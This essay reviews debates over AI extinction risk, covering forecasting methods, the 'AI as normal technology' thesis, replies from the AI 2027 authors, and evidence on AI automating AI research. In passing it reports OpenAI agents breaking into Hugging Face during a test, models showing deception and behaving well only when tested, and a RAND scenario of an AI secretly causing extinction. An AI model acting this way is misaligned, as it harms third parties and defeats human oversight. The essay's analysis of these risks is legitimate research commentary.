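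AI has continued to outpace forecasts. METR measures the longest software task a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Forecasters sometimes err in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a benchmark on which they expected too much progress, though Epoch AI thinks this may have been chance.

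In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Underestimating AI's abilities is therefore not good evidence that someone also underestimates its dangers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Sceptics can no longer argue that the lower estimates of AI risk came from the better forecasters, but these results don't make the higher estimates more credible either.

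### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no estimate of extinction risk from AI is good enough for a government to use. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe it without evidence, and they see no reason to treat an estimate of AI risk differently. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate.

One way to estimate the risk is to count similar events in the past, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. No such record exists for extinction by AI. Forecasters have looked to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

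A risk with no record of past disasters can still be estimated from a well-tested theory. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on research and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. Some people estimate when AI will match humans by guessing how much computation the brain does, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

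That leaves personal judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and that the usual scoring methods can't detect someone who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. It would take a very large number of predictions for their scores to show that the first forecaster is better.

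If the floor is ε, here 0.01, and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure, their scores differ by about ε on average for those events, and so by about ε², or 0.0001, over all events. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so luck shifts an average over N predictions by about √(0.1/N). This error falls well below 0.0001 only when N reaches roughly 1/ε⁴, or 100 million predictions. Under the Brier score, another common measure, the difference is about ε³ and the required number is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

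Forecasters therefore risk little by exaggerating, and they may be rewarded for it. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so anyone unsure of the right figure has reason to choose a high one. People who fear AI are also more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and in some circles a high estimate has become a sign of commitment.

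Narayanan and Kapoor base their conclusion partly on the political principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models, for instance, would have to justify the ban to everyone who benefits from those models. They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk.

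This last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest, because if nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by AI, it is unclear how anyone can know that a restriction would raise it. A reader made this objection in the comments on the essay and added that policies should also help on balance if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor also set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom. That principle is defensible for lawmakers, but it has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high.

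Another comment on the essay points out that low and high estimates are both ambiguous. The probability of an asteroid strike is clear because it means the chance of a strike if nobody intervened. AI risk has no such baseline, since developers try to make their products controllable anyway. Someone who says "1%" may mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but people will deal with it. The three worried experts who became more hopeful once politicians took notice meant the latter, so it would be a mistake to cite their lower estimates as a reason for politicians to stop paying attention.

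### Risks that may be zero

Critics often call extinction by AI a speculative risk, meaning one whose probability could be zero. Nuclear war is certainly possible, because the weapons exist and the United States used two in 1945. Its probability may be hard to estimate, but it isn't zero. Extinction by AI could be impossible if, for example, nobody can build a system capable of it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster sees a 10% chance that an AI takeover is possible and, if it is, a 5% chance that it will happen this century. Her overall estimate is 0.5%. If she also sees a 0.5% chance of a nuclear war that would kill as many people, the expected deaths are equal. But she thinks it 90% likely that money spent on preventing a takeover will achieve nothing, because a takeover is impossible. This makes research into whether a takeover is possible unusually valuable, and it favours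 measures that would be useful even if it isn't. It doesn't justify treating the 0.5% as zero, because she doesn't know whether a takeover is possible.

The contrast with nuclear weapons is also less sharp for extinction than for war. No nuclear war has come close to killing everyone, and forecasters disagree about how likely that is too. In the 2022 tournament, the nuclear experts' median estimate for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%, according to figures quoted in reader comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The experts' estimate was about seven times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for AI. Anyone who rejects the AI estimates because of such disagreement should also reject the nuclear ones. Governments would still worry about nuclear war because it could kill hundreds of millions of people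 without causing extinction.

### Extinction or catastrophe?

Several critics want discussion of AI risk to focus less on extinction and more on catastrophe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supported him, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that nobody needed to worry about extinction.

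Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over or will do so soon. He expects superintelligence eventually, but argues that even if it had a motive to kill every human, it would need a way to do it. He thinks the people who predict extinction underrate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. The best-known extinction scenario comes from a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Marcus finds the scenario unconvincing, but values the book as a call to take AI risk seriously.

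He agrees that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, and he calls the growing concentration of power in AI companies highly dangerous. He is terrified that people at these companies carry on with work they think may be deadly. But he rejects the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and most experts agree with him. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert in the 2026 survey gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by then, and extinction must be less likely than that. The same expert gave a 10% chance by 2100, however, so someone can be right about 2030 without having addressed most of the danger.

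RAND, an American research organisation, examined possible routes to extinction in a 2025 study that Breakthrough Journal criticises. By the journal's account, RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. RAND found it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by deliberately changing the climate, because it might be able to secretly produce huge amounts of extremely potent greenhouse gases. The journal asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also build more warheads.

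The question exposes an inconsistency that can be resolved in two ways. If no AI could secretly run industry on that scale, the climate scenario fails and the study overstated the danger. If one could, it could also build warheads, and the study was wrong to rule out nuclear extinction. The journal's two writers favour the first reading and describe many of the scenarios as speculative at best. But they call a nuclear holocaust that AI helped to cause unthinkable, even if some people survived, and they want governments to plan for how humans might use and misuse AI.

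### How much does AI add?

The Breakthrough Journal argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and notes that human hackers had used many of the methods in the Hugging Face break-in for decades. On this view, only the marginal risk, the risk that AI adds, should count. A warning that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon therefore overstates the danger if it counts information they could have found in a library.

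The best direct test so far is a randomised trial in biology, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. One group could use language models from mid-2025 and the other only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

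The trial did not show that AI helped at all, because that interval includes 1, but the interval also includes 2.6, so AI might more than double a novice's chances. Very few participants finished the whole sequence, which makes the comparison of completion rates especially weak. The participants were beginners, so the result doesn't show what AI would do for a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill. The trial is good evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn an amateur into a maker of viruses, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

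The evidence on later models is mainly forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts thought this chance would rise substantially if language models reached certain scores on tests. These forecasts address marginal risk, but they are still judgements about a rare event, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about scoring forecasts apply to them.

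### A low bar for large harms

The philosopher Huw Price thinks much of the argument about probabilities misses the point. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he states a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He argues that the 2023 *Nature* editorial broke this rule by dismissing existential risks as "fearmongering narratives".

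Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people aboard. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman they thought it was about 1 in 100. Price thinks a technology that might kill eight billion people should meet a much stricter standard. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

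Price admits that the comparison is imperfect. The engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas the scientists who fear AI are talking about machines that do not yet exist, and equally eminent colleagues disagree with them. But he denies that the lack of firm probabilities makes the cases fundamentally different. There were no large statistical trials of the seals either. Decision-makers constantly have to work with rough estimates from experts, and a government that waits for better ones is choosing to do nothing in the meantime.

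Price places the burden of proof on the opposite side from Narayanan and Kapoor, although all three agree that it should depend on which mistake is worse. Price compares the matter to a criminal court, which demands strong evidence from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. He thinks the terrible mistake would be to ignore a real danger, so those who dismiss the danger need the strong evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about restricting freedom because of a danger that doesn't exist. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Price is asking governments to take the risk seriously and Narayanan and Kapoor are objecting to restrictions. Weak evidence may be enough to justify monitoring and research, while a ban may need much stronger evidence.

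A rule that gives weight to tiny probabilities can be abused, as a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You don't believe him, but however small you think the chance is that he'll keep his promise, he can name a fortune so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. By the same logic, anyone could justify banning any technology by describing a large enough disaster.

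Price calls the objection reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearly 40,000 times his aviation standard. His reply depends on the numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, and they suspect the superforecasters' figures are vast overestimates too. They see a version of the trick in the claim that extinction would be almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future generations. With a loss that large, AI risk would outrank everything else at any probability above zero.

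### What a measure would have to achieve

The mugger needs an unlimited prize. If the loss is finite, there is a probability below which a measure isn't worth its cost, and simple arithmetic shows where it lies. Suppose that a disaster would kill 330 million people, about the population of the United States, and that a government values each life at $10 million. The loss is then $3.3 quadrillion, or $3,300,000 billion. A proposed measure costs $10 billion a year. It breaks even when

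yearly probability × share of the risk removed × $3.3 quadrillion = $10 billion.

If the measure removes 1% of the risk, it breaks even at a yearly probability of about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300. If it removes 0.01%, it breaks even at about 3%, or 1 in 33. Even if it removed all of the risk, it would cost more than it was worth if the yearly probability were below about 1 in 330,000.

These figures are illustrative, but they can be compared with the forecasts. Spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.04% a year and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.005%. The measure is worth buying if it removes at least 0.8% of the risk on the experts' figure, or about 6% on the superforecasters'. On either figure, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth the price, and one that removes a thousandth is not. For a cheap measure, how much of the risk it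 removes can therefore matter more than which group is right about the danger.

The probabilities matter again when measures are expensive. If a halt to AI development cost $1 trillion a year in lost benefits, it would have to remove about three-quarters of the risk to be worthwhile, using the experts' estimate. Using the superforecasters' estimate, even a halt that removed all the risk would cost about six times what it was worth, counting only those 330 million lives. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, no probability could justify them.

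Nobody can directly measure how much a law reduces the chance of extinction, but smaller questions are easier to test. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from helping with a virus can remove only the risk the chatbot adds. Its value therefore depends on the results of a trial like Hong and colleagues' with current models, and on whether a determined user could get around the safeguard or switch to a model without one.

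## Is AI an ordinary technology that will spread slowly enough to manage?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave time to notice problems and correct them. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and that governments should treat it as they have treated earlier powerful technologies. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They give no probabilities, and describe their account as the median outcome they expect.

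### From invention to diffusion

A new AI method changes society only after several stages. Invention produces the method, and innovation turns it into a product. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, sometimes with changes to laws, habits and company structures. The table builds on a legal example from Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review scholarship. Its measures and obstacles come from Narayanan's lecture slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

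| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A company trains a better language model | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | A developer builds a legal research tool on it | Trials with professionals | Capable models are often unreliable |
| Adoption | A lawyer starts to use the tool | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
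| Diffusion | Law firms take it up en masse | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Even invention may be slower than it looks. The number of papers on AI doubles in under two years, but researchers neglected neural networks for decades and have relied on one design, the transformer, for most of the last ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on invention being slow, because they think benefits and risks come mainly from the use of AI. Faster invention would not by itself bring those effects sooner.

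Turning AI models into useful products is harder than one might expect from their test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models are good at, more than the judgement needed for a legal filing. Products also have to be reliable, and in many fields that takes practice in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars couldn't learn by crashing, so developers let them onto harder roads only as they improved on easier ones, which took more than two decades. Software that deals with customers has a milder version of this problem, because its mistakes cost money and much of what it would need to know about the company isn't written down.

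Buyers also hesitate to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Epic, a medical software company, had a more complex tool for detecting sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was a prescription for antibiotics to treat sepsis, which meant a doctor had already spotted the problem.

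Chatbots are less of an exception to the slow spread of AI than they seem. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The essay's main example of slow diffusion is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity's benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from electric power only after they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Software can also spread slowly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that Bell Labs began work on the Unix operating system in 1969 and a free version, Linux, appeared in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt Linux until 2012.

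### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" confuses the debate, which should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they see little sense in asking whether AI is smarter than people unless the comparison is with people who use AI.

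The distinction between capability and power affects where each side would place safeguards. Greater capability might give AI systems more power, which might lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can decline to hand over power. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from acquiring power, so they try to ensure that its aims will be acceptable when it does.

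Chess is an obvious counterexample to the claim about people who use AI, since a grandmaster with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that fast calculation is an advantage in chess but in few real tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These are the essay's clearest testable predictions.

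Neither prediction has clearly failed so far. By 2026 language models were better at forecasting than the typical member of the public but not better than superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's straight-line projection has them matching superforecasters around mid-2027. The forecasting prediction fails only if AI then clearly outperforms trained teams using simple software. On persuasion, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The essay had already discounted a similar experiment on the grounds that people often give to charity voluntarily. That is a fair reason not to count the prediction as refuted, but the new result makes it harder to believe that human persuaders are already close to the limit.

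People can stay in control of an AI system without approving its every action. They can audit the system before they use it, monitor it for odd behaviour, install circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and give it access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it, much as factory work moved from manual labour to running machines. They think the market will drive most of this oversight, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying, and they think regulation should reinforce that incentive.

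They concede that firms will always be tempted to save money by letting AI do larger tasks unsupervised, but they expect the danger of doing so to hold firms back. It will do that only if the firm that saves the money also bears the losses when something goes wrong.

### Accidents, races and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor hold developers and users responsible for preventing accidents, and expect competition to make this harder where the harm from a company's poor safety falls on others. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners all left others to bear such harm until governments held them accountable for it. Narayanan and Kapoor see an AI arms race as another case of this problem, and would address it industry by industry.

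Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, while Tesla faces lawsuits and regulators. They believe that safety helped to cause commercial success. But this is a sample of only four companies, and a car crash has an obvious victim and an identifiable manufacturer. Some uses of AI will be less like cars than like social media, which the essay itself offers as a counterexample. Researchers still dispute what harm social media algorithms do, market forces did not make the companies careful, and regulators were slow to act.

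Slow adoption therefore does not make AI manageable if governments respond even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the pace of regulation is a problem even if the spread of AI never speeds up. They add that a sudden rush to use AI in consequential tasks could happen too quickly for regulators to intervene in time, so they want to track how quickly new applications spread.

They are less worried about arms races between countries, because a country that uses unsafe AI will mostly hurt itself. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose accidents mainly harm the country that runs them. But this comparison works only if military AI is left out. The essay excludes it because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable in an essay about commerce, but it gives governments no reason to worry less about autonomous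 weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a misaligned system will fail before anyone trusts it with anything important. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals them. Its owner will switch it off and its maker will redesign it, so it will never run a factory, let alone take over the world to make paperclips. But a cleverer system might behave well in tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They class catastrophic misalignment as speculative and rely mainly on defences outside the model.

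OpenAI's agents failed an early test in July 2026, and OpenAI responded with delays and new safeguards, as one would expect from the essay's argument. But the harm happened during the test itself. The agents broke into Hugging Face before they were deployed, so cautious deployment could not have protected it. The incident counts against the essay's claim that the risks arise mainly from deployment, at least for systems that can reach the internet before they are deployed.

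### When AI does the AI research

Two weeks before the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) summarises it as a scenario in which AI agents become better than humans at virtually every task within two years. Their group, the AI Futures Project, later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

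The group argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, while the essay considers only the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to buy an AI system for sepsis, but by the group's account one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. The chatbot on the social network X called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and millions of people kept asking it questions once it returned.

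Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, later in 2025. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The gap between 12% and 76% is so wide that the two surveys must have used different questions or reached different kinds of doctor, and neither figure measures how often a chatbot changed a treatment.

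The pair reply more generally that people can have access to a product without using it. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technical publisher, that almost a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users chose them on a given day.

The AI Futures Project's main argument is about AI companies, so it would be unaffected even if hospitals and law firms were as slow to adopt AI as Narayanan and Kapoor say. AI companies are good at using AI, face little regulation and can put a new model to work at once. If AI takes over their research, each generation can help to build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The group expects this process to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that they overcome the obstacles to adoption elsewhere, for example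 by helping to cut through bureaucracy.

The group also disputes the speed limits themselves. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades only because the AI of the time needed far more data than a person does, which could change. This is convincing about driving, but less so about medicine, where a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse however clever the researcher is. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict a gradual increase in automation rather than a sudden jump. The group replies that its own forecast has no jump either, and a continuous increase can still be steep enough to be dangerous.

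Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits on AI's power are largely external, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

By July 2026 the concession was no longer confined to footnotes. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct unless and until there is a discontinuity. The version in AI as Normal Technology gives recursive self-improvement as an example of a discontinuity. He also explained why that possibility didn't worry him. Still, the proviso narrows the claim, because the pair had said in their 2025 guide that their framework would hold even if AI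 began to improve itself.

### Is electricity the right comparison?

Other critics question the comparison with earlier technologies. Prospect's article called AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the broad automation Narayanan expects would be highly abnormal even if it came slowly. This is partly a dispute over the word "normal", since Narayanan and his co-author also expect profound changes to work. But the word matters if it leads officials to assume that existing laws are enough.

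In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts much of the economic case for seeing AI as an ordinary technology. More than three years after ChatGPT's launch, economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but radiologists' employment and wages were rising. Thompson is more pessimistic about safety. He writes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. AI models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not foresee, and he thinks this could justify keeping some of them off the market.

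Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 that their argument about slow diffusion concerned jobs and the economy. Slow diffusion does not protect anyone against misuse, because an attacker does not need to retrain staff or get approval from a compliance department. Misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan do not apply their argument to AI-assisted hackers, so the essay does not support the claim that there will be plenty of time to deal with them.

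### What both camps agree on

On 12 November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and two of Kokotajlo's colleagues. The researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted the statement, and its eleven points largely concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until something like strong AGI exists, and that if someone builds and deploys it within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have been wrong.

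The two camps' forecasts are closer for the near future than for the distant one. All five forecasters thought in 2025 that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030 and his colleagues' were 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. All five also thought AI might soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. So neither a record benchmark score nor a chatbot's silly mistake is evidence for one camp over the other.

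The statement's agreement on safety is more surprising. Both camps say that alignment is unsolved, that tests often miss misalignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI control data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They want independent audits, more technical expertise in government, and monitoring for companies secretly using AI to make very rapid progress. Someone who believes that AI is normal technology can therefore support much of what people worried about AI risk are asking for. The camps disagree mainly about restrictions on who may build powerful models, and about how much to rely on alignment once AI surpasses humans.

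The statement says that AI won't be able to operate autonomously for long periods before it reaches strong AGI. That description soon became dated. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, saw mounting evidence that agents could work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

### What the 2026 figures can show

Surveys of American businesses mostly fit the slow view. The share of firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, about six percentage points a year, it would take almost five more years for half of all firms to use AI. New technologies often spread faster once they catch on, so this is only a rough guide. The figure also doesn't measure how much each firm uses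 AI, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised around it.

Large companies are adopting AI agents faster, but with little visible effect on profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey the consulting firm published in August, found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These companies look like the factory owners who bought electric motors before redesigning their factories. It is equally possible that the agents are not very useful, and a survey of managers is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

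Software is a better test, because programmers were early users of AI and their output is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A 30% increase in releases is not trivial, but someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find customers. The study shows that these steps limit the benefits of today's tools, not that AI will be unable to do them later.

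All three measures concern the whole economy, where even the AI Futures Project expects gradual change before strong AGI. The group's forecast depends on what happens inside a few companies, where the reported figures have risen much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

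These figures are evidence against a simple version of the diffusion argument. At least one kind of organisation has changed how it works within months, as the AI Futures Project said it would. But the study of software releases shows that the share of code AI writes does not measure how much it contributes to progress, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed still needed human intervention. Companies that sell AI also have a reason to make it look capable. In May 2026, Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues noticed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the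 prompt or the code.

Independent evidence is scarce. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, but they suggest that agents are better at engineering than at judging what counts as a good answer. If so, that judgement may become the bottleneck.

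Forecasts of what comes next differ widely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of it would be AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that people might soon build an AI that could develop its own successor. Thompson reports that Clark puts the chance of this at 60% by 2028.

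If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, progress in models should be accelerating. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration. The index is built from benchmarks, so it may miss abilities they do not test. It may also be too early to tell, because most of the rise in Anthropic's figure came after February and the models that benefited may not be finished yet.

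## Do warnings about future AI draw attention from present harms?

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous mostly agree that it is already doing damage, for example through biased hiring software and deepfakes. According to the distraction argument, warnings of a future catastrophe, even if true, make these harms worse by drawing away attention and resources that people would otherwise use to reduce them.

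The argument spread in mid-2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased AI, saw the talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that AI causes real harm and that people should focus on that harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

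Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It argues that this image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Price and Connelly (2023) replied the following month in *Nature and the Machines*, with an objection that Price later repeated in *Big bang, low bar*.

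AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, accepts that AI poses long-term risks. But in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while existing models already need governing. They add that money and influence follow the attention. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

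Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the argument in November 2026. He told Axios that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that existential risk is "stealing all the attention" (Mills 2026, *Wharton's Mollick*). He is especially concerned about jobs, and wants policies that encourage firms to use AI to help their staff instead of replacing them.

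These critics differ in whose attention they worry about. Mollick is talking mainly about public conversation. Joy Buolamwini warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention. The argument may therefore be about the public, legislators or research money, and it could be right about one and wrong about another. Richards and colleagues, who worried more about problems outside AI, suggested that distraction might occur because people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from one another about what matters.

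### Four supposed effects

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from its versions in the press. It begins with the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It helps technology executives to dominate discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
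4. It leads politicians to aim legislation at AI that doesn't exist yet.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, and some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms.

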